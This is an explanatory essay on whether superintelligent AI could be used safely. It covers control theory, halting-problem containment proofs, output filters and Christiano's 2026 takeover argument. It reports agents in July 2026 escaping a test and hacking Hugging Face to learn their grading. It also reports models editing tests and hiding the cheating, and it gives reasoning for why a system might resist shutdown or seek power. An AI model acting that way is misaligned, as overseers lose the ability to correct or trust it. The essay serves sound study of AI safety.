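# Can superintelligent AI be used safely, and what would safe use require?

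## What it means to use a superintelligence safely

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of AI systems, that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, but many of the leading AI companies have said they intend to. Researchers disagree about whether people could use such a system without losing control of it, and no one can test this directly. The evidence comes from mathematical proofs, experiments on existing, weaker systems, and other hazardous industries such as nuclear power. Each kind of evidence needs a further argument that it applies to superintelligence.

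The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the usual definition, which is any kind of mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* gives the other common definition, which is AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement calls for a prohibition on such AI, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and others signed it in October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

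The definition of superintelligence varies between sources. The institute's own press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most" where the statement has "essentially all". A program that beat every human at two thirds of all mental work and failed at the rest would meet the looser definition but not the stricter one. The institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, gave an even stricter definition in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, where he described a machine, or a cluster of them, smarter than all eight billion people together.

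Another source of confusion is President Trump's order of 29 September 2026, which told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, the order changes only the name, because the new term takes over the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people set, including spam filters.

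### Agents, reward and misalignment

Much of the worry concerns agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps towards a goal, often with access to tools such as a web browser or a computer's command line. When a program only answers a question, people can read the answer before acting on it, but an agent told to repair a company's software may take hundreds of actions before anyone reviews them.

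Developers train many such systems by reward, a method called reinforcement learning. The developer writes a rule that scores each attempt. The system tries many actions, and the training procedure adjusts it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Over a task of T steps, training favours the behaviour with the highest expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where each r is the reward at one step. The developer's intention affects that sum only through the scoring rule, so if the rule doesn't match the intention, training still favours the behaviour that scores highest.

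Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. The standard illustration is Bostrom's machine that maximises paperclips and turns the Earth into a paperclip factory. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, also recount a less familiar variant in which capping the goal does not help. The machine is told to make exactly one million paperclips and then shut down. It can never be certain that it counted correctly, so another count always raises the probability of success a little, and it ends up converting the planet into counting equipment. Burden et al. caution that such stories assume a machine that maximises expected value without limit. Humans are intelligent and do not obviously behave that way, and nobody knows whether a superintelligence would.

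Alignment also has a formal definition, due to a writer named Worley and quoted by Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*. Let U_H(x) be the value that a human H places on outcome x, and U_A(x) the value that the AI system A places on it. Then A is aligned with H over a set of choices X if, for every x and y in X,

U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

In words, whenever the human ranks y at least as high as x, so does the system. A single reversed pair makes the system misaligned. A system that is indifferent between all outcomes satisfies the definition, so alignment in this sense does not guarantee that the system will do useful work. The definition also covers only the set X. A system might agree with its users about every choice an office assistant could face but disagree about choices that only a far more capable system would have. Good behaviour in a weak system is therefore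 limited evidence about a strong one, even if both have the same preferences.

### Limiting what a system can do, or shaping what it wants

The British mathematician I. J. Good identified the control problem in 1965, in a passage that Burden et al. reprint. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that "the machine is docile enough to tell us how to keep it ...".

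People often quote Good's passage for the intelligence explosion and leave out the condition, which is the harder part. Good proposed that the machine itself tell us how to control it. But its advice is worth having only if the machine is already honest and cooperative enough to advise us well. Establishing that is most of the problem, and Good offered no way to do it. The passage is speculation, as was nearly everything written on the subject before 2000.

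Bostrom later divided control methods into two kinds. Capability control limits what a system can do. Operators can confine it to a restricted environment, fit a shut-off mechanism, or install tripwires that halt it if it does something suspicious. Motivational control shapes the system's goals so that it would do no harm even without those restraints. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, reports general agreement that capability control is at best a temporary measure. He also thinks developers probably have to build in the right goals from the start rather than add them after deployment.

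Either good motives or strong limits could in principle be enough alone to keep a superintelligence safe. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) states that a system perfectly aligned with its developers stays controllable, while a misaligned one might still be controllable if the safety measures around it are strong enough. An operator who doubts the system's motives can therefore fall back on the limits, at least while they hold.

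Loss of control is the state in which people can no longer correct, restrict or stop an AI system, and it comes in degrees. Uuk and colleagues report a scheme that sorts cases by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard the damage is to interrupt). A deviation causes minor harm that is easy to interrupt. Bounded loss of control causes severe harm that people can end, while strict loss of control causes severe harm that they cannot readily end. Whether a superintelligence is safe to use depends on whether using it would lead to strict loss of control.

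It is hard to tell from experiments how likely current systems are to go that way. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They called the overall case "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the quality of the evidence rather than a probability. None of the studies scored highly on whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory, and all concern systems available by mid-2025.

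### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy uses one example to distinguish four meanings of being "in control" of a capable machine. A passenger in a self-driving car says, "Please stop the car!"

Under *explicit* control, the car brakes at once, even in the middle of the highway. The passenger keeps full control but is less safe. Yampolskiy put the voice assistants of 2020 in this category.

Under *implicit* control, the car applies some common sense and stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. The passenger gives up the choice of exactly when and where to stop. That is usually a good trade, but a passenger who smells smoke might want to stop immediately, even in the middle of the highway.

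Under *aligned* control, the AI also guesses the reason for the order. The car guesses from its model of the passenger that they need a restroom, so it drives on to the next rest stop. The passenger now depends on that guess instead of the literal order. If the passenger was actually carsick, the guess is wrong and the rest stop is too far away. Uuk and colleagues call this "intention-based control" to distinguish it from alignment in the broader sense.

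Under *delegated* control, the passenger gives no order, and the car stops at a gym because its model predicts that a workout would do the passenger good. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of the field, defines this as a system deciding for itself what is best for the person in the long term. The passenger has given up any say over whether to stop. Yampolskiy comments that the AI is in control, however kind it may be. People can also drift into this position without any machine resisting them. Uuk and colleagues describe "passive" loss of control, in which competitive pressure and trust lead people to hand over important decisions until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee.

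Yampolskiy argues that humans give unsafe orders, so a machine that obeys them is unsafe, and a machine that overrides them takes away their control. In *The Uncontrollability of AI*, his popular version of the argument in Daily Philosophy, he writes that humanity "can either be protected or respected, but not both".

This argument seems too quick, because the four kinds of control measure how freely a system interprets an order but not whether the person can overrule the interpretation. Suppose two cars under aligned control are both heading for the rest stop when the passenger shouts "No, here!" If one pulls over and the other drives on, only the second is out of control in the sense that matters for catastrophe. The trade-off between obedience and protection is real, but a person who can still correct the machine has not yet lost much by letting it interpret orders. The car example cannot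 show whether people would keep that power to correct a superintelligence.

### Three standards of safety

People who disagree about whether safe use is feasible are often answering different questions, three of which appear in Hardin's press release. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asks for AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", which is a guarantee that nothing will ever go wrong. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, describes the proposal as a demand for "adequate safety measures", which implies some tolerable level of risk. Hardin's own text recommends controllable tools that solve specific problems, which would need to be safe only on a bounded task. Bengio and Russell signed the same sentence, which makes development wait for broad scientific consensus that it will proceed "safely and controllably" but does not specify the level of safety required.

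Suppose a mathematics department asks a superintelligence to prove one open conjecture in Lean, a formal language in which a small program checks every step. The system has no network connection, only the proof file leaves the room, and the staff wipe the system when the job is done. This may be feasible as a bounded task, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and so nobody has to trust the system to be right. The remaining dangers are specific, such as a flaw in the checker, a leak through the hardware, or a staff member whom the system persuades to help it.

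If the department keeps the machine for thirty years and uses it for everything, safety becomes a matter of tolerable risk, which has to be stated as a number. If the chance of an irreversible catastrophe were one in a thousand each year, the chance over thirty years would be 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3 per cent. Hardly anyone would accept that in exchange for better mathematics. A far smaller yearly figure might be acceptable, but the department would have to show that the figure is right, and nobody currently has a superintelligence from which to measure it.

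No one can guarantee the department that a superintelligence will be used safely, and no one could have done so before the thirty years began. Something as simple as a cleaner plugging in a cable could make its use unsafe. Bridges and aircraft aren't guaranteed to be safe either.

Yampolskiy deliberately requires a guarantee that superintelligence is safe. He grants that the best anyone can hope for is "safer AI", but replies that where human survival is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". That is a strong argument for tolerating only an extremely low risk, but it does not show that the only acceptable risk is zero. He also analyses the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because whoever solves the hardest version of the problem has solved the easier ones. That is true, but failure on the hardest version is little evidence that the easier ones can't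 be solved. Yampolskiy calls a program that plays noughts and crosses "fully controllable, explainable and safe", and nearly everything in dispute lies between that program and his worst case.

Tolerable risk is the appropriate standard for a technology that people intend to keep using. Safe use means getting wanted work from a system while the chance of irreversible catastrophe stays below a stated level for as long as anyone uses it. A system that stays switched off does not meet this definition because it does no work, and one year without a catastrophe is not enough because the limit applies for the whole period of use.

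### The position in late 2026

The question has become practical because AI systems now do much of the work of building AI systems. On 17 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it intends for complex professional projects such as building financial models and scientific work, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026); the company had recently resumed training its most capable systems after a pause, with their internet access cut off. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator Zvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that this is its first externally released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in the company's own safety policy. Bauschard's *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (2026) recounts that in the same month an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude released a claimed proof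 of the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. On more ordinary research, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working alone succeeded at 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and at 35 per cent of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A system that fails at more than half of the research tasks that take a person a few hours does not outperform all humans at nearly everything, so none of these is a superintelligence. Experts disagree about how long that will remain true. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told CBS News in September that current systems are "nowhere near" general human ability,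 while Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reported in November that some experts think superintelligence may arrive as soon as next year.

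## Whether mathematics rules out control

A mathematical proof can be checked without building a superintelligence. If someone proved that control is impossible, no safety measure could change that, and the only safe choice would be not to build such a system. Some researchers think computer science already contains such a proof. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known version, which rests on a result Alan Turing published in the 1930s.

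### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that adds two numbers finishes. A program that tries 1, 2, 3 and so on until it finds a number that is both even and odd never does. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish. Running the program and waiting doesn't settle this, because a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day. Even very small programs can be hard to judge. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a machine with five working states that stops after 47,176,870 steps, and one with six that takes more than 10^36534 steps. Someone watching the six-state machine could not tell it from one that never stops.

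Turing showed that no program can correctly determine whether any given program will eventually finish or run forever. Suppose a perfect checker existed. Someone could then write a program called Contrary that runs a copy of the checker on Contrary's own code. If the checker returns "finishes", Contrary enters an endless loop. If it returns "runs forever", Contrary stops at once. The checker is wrong either way, and the same construction works against any checker, so no perfect checker can exist. Mathematicians call a yes-or-no question undecidable when no program can answer it correctly in every case.

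### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues assume, generously, that engineers can state in precise code what counts as harming a human. They then ask whether a checker called Harm could decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people, and they prove in six steps that it could not.

1. Suppose that Harm always gives the right answer.
2. Take any computation T. It runs in isolation, so running it hurts nobody.
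3. Write a program called HaltHarm, which runs T and then, once T has finished, does something that certainly harms people.
4. HaltHarm harms people if T finishes. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful line.
5. Run Harm on HaltHarm. The answer "harmful" means that T finishes, and the answer "harmless" means that it runs forever.
6. Harm has now solved the halting problem for every T, which is impossible, so no such checker exists.

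To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that it could run any program that any computer can run, and that it could take at least one harmful action. Both assumptions seem reasonable. They also cite Rice's theorem of 1953, which extends Turing's result to every question about what a program does, except questions with the same answer for all programs. They suggest that people might therefore be unable to tell whether a machine is superintelligent.

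The proof is correct, but it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that no single checker can be right about every program. That applies equally to the apps on a phone, so the halting problem gives no reason to think a superintelligence is more dangerous than a phone. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that the result is this general. They point out that people run billions of programs with no proof that none of them will start a nuclear war, and are confident for practical purposes that none will. They doubt that this "practical safety" extends to a superintelligence, but they grant that computability theory cannot settle the question.

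*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) points out that Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding whether any given program has a non-trivial behavioral trait, but does not rule out settling the question for a particular program. This matters because an operator has to judge only one system.

Fox also argues that containment may not be undecidable. Rice's theorem concerns only a program's outputs, whereas containment may depend on how the program computes them. A program could write a secret into memory, where an observer might read it, and erase it before giving a harmless answer. This argument seems weaker, because the six steps above do not use Rice's theorem. If HaltHarm leaks a secret instead of hurting someone, and T itself leaks nothing, then HaltHarm is contained only if T never finishes, which leads to the same contradiction. Fox himself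 expects containment to turn out to be undecidable.

### A checker that may refuse

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it whenever it would do harm "and allows it otherwise". Their impossibility result depends on that second condition. Keeping every machine switched off would prevent all harm, but it wouldn't meet their definition because it would also block harmless programs. A checker can block every harmful program if operators accept that it will also block some harmless ones.

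Suppose programs control a hospital's drug pump, and harm means a single dose of more than 10 units. A checker reads the text of each program once, without running it. It accepts the program only if every dose instruction either specifies a fixed dose of at most 10 units or caps the dose at 10.

| Program | Is it harmful? | Checker's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Give 4 units, three times | No | Accept |
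| Give 50 units | Yes | Reject |
| Run T; once it finishes, give 50 units | Only if T finishes | Reject |
| Work out 2 + 2 and give that many units | No | Reject |
| Work out 2 + 2, cap the result at 10 and give that many units | No | Accept |

The program that runs T is a small version of HaltHarm. The checker rejects it without determining whether T finishes. If T runs forever, the hospital has rejected a harmless program and lost some usefulness but no safety. The uncapped sum is also harmless, and its programmer can get it accepted by adding the cap. A more sophisticated checker would accept more programs. Turing's result implies only that any checker that never accepts a harmful program will reject some harmless ones.

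Writing obscure code would not help a hostile superintelligence, because the checker would reject a program too tangled for any human to understand. To do damage, the superintelligence would have to exploit a mistake in the checker or cause a kind of harm that the rule doesn't cover, such as giving a permitted dose to the wrong patient.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. Engineers already use formal verification to prove properties of restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. Alfonseca and colleagues think this cannot help with a superintelligence, which would take in the state of the whole world and work on problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change. They are only partly right, because the check can apply to the machine's output instead of the machine itself, as when the mathematics department in the previous section checks each proof and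 ignores how the system found it. But nobody can write a rule for "this plan to end poverty harms no one" that is as clear as "no dose above 10 units". The obstacle there is defining harm, a problem that Alfonseca and colleagues assumed at the start was solved.

### Systems that have to stop

A designer can also avoid the problem by never building programs that are hard to check. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, and they stress the word "arbitrary". They propose starting with a few parts proven to have a desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. This method can produce infinitely many systems, all with that property. They also require each system to stop after a finite number of steps.

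The requirement to stop removes the contradiction in the proof. Suppose HaltHarm must stop within a million steps. A checker on any laptop can run T for a million steps and see whether the harmful line comes up. No program can always tell whether T will ever finish, but the checker only needs to know whether T finishes within the limit.

Real computers have finite memory, so the halting problem doesn't strictly arise for them. A machine with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states, and it must either stop or return to a state it has already been in. Melo and colleagues argue that this doesn't help in practice, because even one megabit of memory allows 2^1,000,000 states, and they suggest a practical limit nearer 2^80. They also say that checking a computer takes a much larger computer, but about twice the memory is enough to simulate the machine and count its steps. The check would still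 take far too long to be practical.

It is less clear that the method covers learned neural networks, which make up today's leading AI systems. Training, not an engineer, sets the numbers inside such a network, called weights. A standard network passes its input through a fixed series of additions, multiplications and simple functions, so it always stops, and a tester could in principle try every input. But an input of L bits has 2^L possible values, which for a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels is 2^784, or about 10^236. Melo and colleagues call the problem decidable but intractable. They point to an alternative that goes through the regions of input within which a network behaves linearly, but a large network can have an enormous number of those too.

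Building a system from verified parts does not solve this problem. A network made of additions and multiplications that always halt will also halt, but harmless parts don't guarantee a harmless network. Whether a network does harm depends on its weights, so two networks with identical parts can behave in opposite ways. For a learned network, the method therefore proves little beyond halting. Melo and colleagues say that guaranteed halting makes the question of alignment decidable but does not make a system aligned.

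Melo and colleagues also make a more practical proposal, to filter the system's outputs. A separate program, the judge, examines each output, and if it disapproves, the system gives a fixed safe output instead. This works for any network that stops, and nobody has to understand the weights. However, the filter guarantees only what the judge checks. In one of their examples, a network reports how confident it is that a picture shows a cat, and a filter forces the number to lie between 0 and 1. The number can then always be read as a probability, but the network may still report high confidence when the picture shows a dog. They say the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

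Agents create another gap, because the judge approves one output at a time and an agent may produce thousands. When a language model runs in a loop, neither the stopping guarantee nor the judge's approval covers the whole run. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps. In the pump example, 10 units may be a safe dose while a thousand such doses are lethal. If the counter allows 20 such doses in a run, the total cannot exceed 200 units, and a doctor can say whether 200 units is safe.

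Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, add a way of building the time limit into the system's goal:

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t).

Here R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a cost that keeps rising with time t until it exceeds any possible reward. A system that maximises U does best to finish early. This method seems less safe than the counter because it works only if the system really pursues U, and designers cannot be sure that a system will pursue the goal they wrote. The counter works whatever the system pursues, as long as the system cannot tamper with it. Melo and colleagues ran no experiments, so nobody knows how much useful work a highly capable system would still do under such limits.

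### The order "Disobey!"

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, makes a broader case against control, beginning with the burden of proof. He writes that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in it, and that nobody has shown that controlling a superintelligence is possible even in principle. His earlier survey of opinion includes two good replies. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano says that a clean algorithmic problem usually gets either a solution or an impossibility proof within about ten years, so early failures are weak evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is very pessimistic about the outcome in practice, says that a claim of impossibility covers every method anyone will ever think of, so one counterexample would refute it. Yampolskiy reports that Yudkowsky has only ever meant "I can't see any way to do that",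 and does not claim a proof of impossibility.

Yampolskiy then offers his own proof. He imagines a machine that is supposed to carry out every order literally and is told to "Disobey!" Obeying would require it to disobey, and disobeying would also violate the order, so either way the machine is not under complete control.

The order "Disobey!" shows that no machine can comply with every order a person might give. But a soldier couldn't comply with that order either, and armies still function. The machine could report that the order makes no sense and wait for the next one. Its operators could still correct, restrict or stop it, so they would not have lost control. Yampolskiy distinguishes the paradox from an order that is merely impossible, such as "draw a four-sided triangle". The two differ logically, but the operator loses equally little in both cases.

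Yampolskiy's argument against delegated control, in which the machine decides what is best for people, is stronger. Yudkowsky once proposed that an AI should do what humanity would wish if people knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy objects that the AI would then serve this improved humanity, whose values people alive today might find abhorrent, so people today would be neither safe nor in charge. This is a serious objection to the proposal, but it isn't a proof, because it depends on a guess about how much human values would change.

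Yampolskiy sees a trade-off between obedience and protection, but accepts that at some balance point a system could "still be very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk". This is close to safe use as defined earlier. A theorem ruling out safe use would have to show that the chance of catastrophe stays above some level whatever precautions the operators take. Yampolskiy's proof concerns 100 per cent certainty, and neither it nor the halting argument gives a figure for the risk.

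He considers deliberate misuse the hardest point to answer. He argues that either malicious people cannot control the AI, in which case the rest of us can't either, or they can, and it is unsafe. This looks like a false choice, since a bank vault opens for staff but not for robbers. Vaults sometimes fail, but mathematics can't settle how often.

### Ashby's law

The part of Yampolskiy's case most relevant to real systems comes from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. If there are V_D possible disturbances and the controller has V_R responses, the number of different outcomes is at least V_D / V_R. A mechanic with 4 kinds of repair for 12 kinds of fault will therefore get at least 3 different results, only one of which can be what the customer wanted. Roger Conant and Ashby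 later proved that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy reasons that people cannot control a superintelligence because they cannot model it.

But the law assumes that when the controller gives the same response to two different disturbances, two different outcomes follow. Switching something off breaks that assumption. A closed tap stops the water at any pressure, and unplugging a machine with a billion possible outputs leaves it in a single state. Variety matters when operators want to let good outputs through and block bad ones, but they only need to recognise enough acceptable outputs for the system to be useful, and they can reject the rest, as the pump checker does. Conant and Ashby's theorem describes the best and simplest regulator, and an adequate one may be much cruder.

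Ashby also pointed out, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, that a controller that reacts only to errors can never be perfect. A thermostat responds to the cold only after the room has started to cool, so it cannot hold the temperature exactly constant. Houses stay comfortable anyway, because a small error does no harm and the heating corrects it. With a superintelligence, the first error might be one that nobody can correct, and then Ashby's reasoning counts against keeping risk tolerable as well as against perfect control. A system that acts freely has a great many possible actions, and a hostile one will look for an action its operators have no response to. That is a good reason to limit what the system can do, which lowers V_D, before relying on people to react.

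AI safety researchers already plan for imperfect control. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), a set of research priorities discussed by more than 100 participants from 11 countries, defines control as monitoring a system and intervening where needed, often in a feedback loop. It treats control as one layer of protection alongside risk assessment and careful design, with risk thresholds to determine when a danger requires action.

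Operators could also increase their own variety by using other AI systems to help them. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue from the halting problem that full control and perfect alignment are impossible. They propose instead a mixture of AI agents with different goals that keep one another in check, which would leave people with "soft controllability". They tested the idea in ten debates between language models on ethical questions, with 1,029 comments, in which some participants were assigned to disrupt any consensus. Openly available models changed their opinions much more often than proprietary ones, and the researchers interpret this diversity as a source of resilience. However, the study measured changes of opinion and didn't test whether one agent could stop another from doing damage. A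 model that a subversive agent can easily persuade may also be bad at keeping other agents in check.

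## Why control might fail in practice, and reasons to doubt it

No theorem rules out safe use, so the case against it has to rest on how developers build AI systems and how those systems behave. Most versions combine four premises.

1. Developers train AI systems to get high scores. A system that learns this way may end up pursuing the score instead of what its developers intended.
2. Money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a misaligned system would usually have a reason to acquire them and to resist shutdown.
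3. A system more capable than its overseers can find weaknesses in their safeguards that they have missed.
4. The first serious failure may be irreversible, in which case nobody gets to learn from it and try again.

In a 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith explained why this combination would be worse than an ordinary industrial accident. Nuclear contamination spreads and is hard to clean up, but it doesn't spread on purpose or interfere with the people cleaning it up. A misaligned superintelligence would interfere with the people trying to contain it, and would be more skilled than they are.

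### Paul Christiano's version

Paul Christiano made the best-known recent version of this argument in the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto in November 2026. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers supply its reward. He later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he gave the lectures in his own name. In the text he published with Wiblin, he discusses strict loss of control on a world scale, which he calls an AI takeover. He defines it as a situation in which AI systems make the decisions that humans make today, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

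Christiano argues that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. His example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked the software-hosting site Hugging Face to learn how they were being graded. He thinks the incident went almost the same way as a takeover attempt, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) describes how he thinks the same failure could unfold with 2028 systems. A system protecting its scores would prefer people to be distracted and their tools to be compromised. It might take over a company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies, gaining power at each step.

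Paul Christiano has given several estimates of the risk, which are easy to confuse because they have different conditions. The September figures come from his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). The commentator Zvi (2026) quotes the podcast figures in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

| Occasion | Estimated risk of losing control | Condition |
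|---|---|---|
| Statement, September | 4 per cent within one year, 15 per cent within three | All things considered |
| Lectures, November | "something like a coin flip" | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can |
| Podcast, November | Nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent within one year | None stated |
| Podcast, November | Significantly more than 10 per cent within one year | Developers go at full speed, without precautions that would slow them much |

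El Diario de Sonora reported Christiano's 50% risk estimate as a forecast, omitting the condition that developers take the fastest route. He hopes the true probability is much lower because he does not expect them to take that route, but he still calls the risk exceptionally high under realistic policies.

He also told his audience that no quantitative model supports any of these numbers. There is also no set of similar past events from which to calculate how often things go wrong, so any figure, including his, is an opinion. His one-year figure more than doubled in about two months, after AI systems did unexpectedly well at research in mathematics and computer science, and Anthropic and the evaluation group METR reported that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled. These are reasons to expect superintelligence sooner, but they are much less relevant to whether people could control it.

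The podcast figures can be used to roughly separate the chance that superintelligence arrives soon from the chance that people lose control of it. Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nothing slows development. If all the risk came from superintelligence, a risk above 10 per cent would imply a chance above 30 per cent (0.10 ÷ 0.33) of losing control once it existed. People who accept his timing can still reject the 30 per cent. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) notes that Christiano long believed AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. His change of mind therefore deserves more attention than a lifelong pessimist's warning, though it is still a judgement.

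### From high scores to cheating

It is easy to see how training could produce cheating. Suppose an agent has to repair a program, and it scores 1 point if the program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. Looking for the fault works 60 per cent of the time. Editing the tests so that they always pass works every time. The developers notice this and give −1 to any agent they catch editing the tests. If they catch a fraction p of the cheats, cheating earns on average

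(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p,

while honest work earns 0.6. Cheating pays whenever p is below 0.2. An agent can therefore raise its score either by working honestly or by getting better at hiding, and the penalty encourages both. Christiano and Wiblin describe the hiding in real models, which sometimes respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly.

A system that cheats in training might have learned habits that worked on those tasks but would fail elsewhere, rather than a lasting goal of getting high scores. Christiano claims only that training could give agents "misaligned goals correlated with reward", and he thinks recent incidents show that this is more than a theoretical possibility.

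Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who later joined Google DeepMind, gave the standard optimistic reply in a 2019 interview with the research group AI Impacts. He expected AI to improve gradually, so problems would appear in weaker systems first and developers would fix them. He put the chance of a safe outcome at about 90 per cent, even without extra work by people who worry about the long-term future.

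The events of 2026 partly support this reply. Problems did appear early, in systems too weak to do irreversible damage, and Christiano himself says the harms so far have been very small. But the fixes have not kept up. Developers had known about cheating on tests for years and penalised it, yet their agents still cheated on a large scale in July. Shah's argument depends on developers removing the cause of a problem before much stronger systems arrive, and so far they have mostly removed the instances they could see.

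The models behave well far more often than they cheat. Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, two researchers who forecast AI progress, disagreed in November about how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem nice, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. If today's models were hostile whenever they had the chance, people would count that as strong evidence of danger, so their general helpfulness must be slight evidence of safety. It is weaker evidence about systems that could get away with far more.

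### Why a misaligned system might want power

The second premise, which Bostrom called instrumental convergence, is that systems with very different final goals would pursue the same intermediate steps, because those steps are useful for nearly any goal. For example, an AI system might be able to let its operators switch it off now, or keep running and later bring about outcome A, B or C. If its goal ranks these four endings in random order, each has a one in four chance of coming top, so staying on is the better choice for three goals in four. This is true even if the system doesn't fear death or value its own existence. With 99 later outcomes instead of three, staying on is the better choice for 99 goals in 100.

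The argument is weakest in assuming that goals are random. Developers do not choose goals at random, and they can train a system to accept shutdown. Shah made a deeper objection in a 2018 essay on goal-directed behaviour. He pointed out that any behaviour maximises some goal. A robot that only twitches, for example, perfectly satisfies the goal of twitching in exactly that way, and it does so without seeking money or responding to whether anyone is watching. So consistent or clever behaviour does not by itself show that a system has the kind of goal for which power is useful.

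Shah's logical point still holds, but it is less reassuring about the systems that companies now sell. Developers train agents to finish long and difficult jobs, which favours goal-directed systems, unlike Shah's robot. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, adds that gathering resources and keeping options open are ordinary parts of good planning, so training a system to plan better strengthens both. He doubts that keeping the training tasks short would prevent this, since a system can assemble a long plan from many short pieces.

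Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, argued in a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador that humans seek dominance because evolution shaped them as social animals, and that a machine would have no such drive unless somebody built it in. Later evidence counts against this argument. OpenAI's agents took over computers because doing so helped their scores, even though nobody had given them an instinct for domination. LeCun also doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, people have more time, but the premise would still apply to whatever replaces language models.

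Zvi finds it plausible that an AI that wants a high score could end up seeking control of the world, though the two goals are far apart. He reasons that the surest way to get top marks on a very hard task is to control the grading, and that a system that controls the grading has to stop people from taking it back. But he also thinks the process could end earlier. The system might get its reward and lose interest in further control, or decide that continuing was too risky, or people might notice while they could still repair the damage. He thinks many people doubt that such an incident could escalate, and he calls this a key point of disagreement. The evidence from July is consistent with both views, since the agents went much further than their task required but did not try to permanently take over anything outside it.

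### The developers' plan and the shift at human level

Irving describes the leading companies' plans for controlling a superintelligence as variations on three measures. The companies train models to have good character, meaning generally good dispositions or a set of rules to live by. They use increasingly capable models to help supervise and train other models. They also closely monitor the models' behaviour and internal workings so that they can catch bad behaviour and train it away.

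He thinks this combination could work but knows of no strong argument that it will. All the evidence for it comes from models that remain below human level in important respects, and he expects a sharp change when models pass the people supervising them. Until then, a person can usually tell whether a model's work is good and correct it when it isn't. After that, the models' own judgements increasingly determine what counts as good work and become the feedback that trains the next models. An error in one generation's judgement could then pass to the next without any person being able to recognise it.

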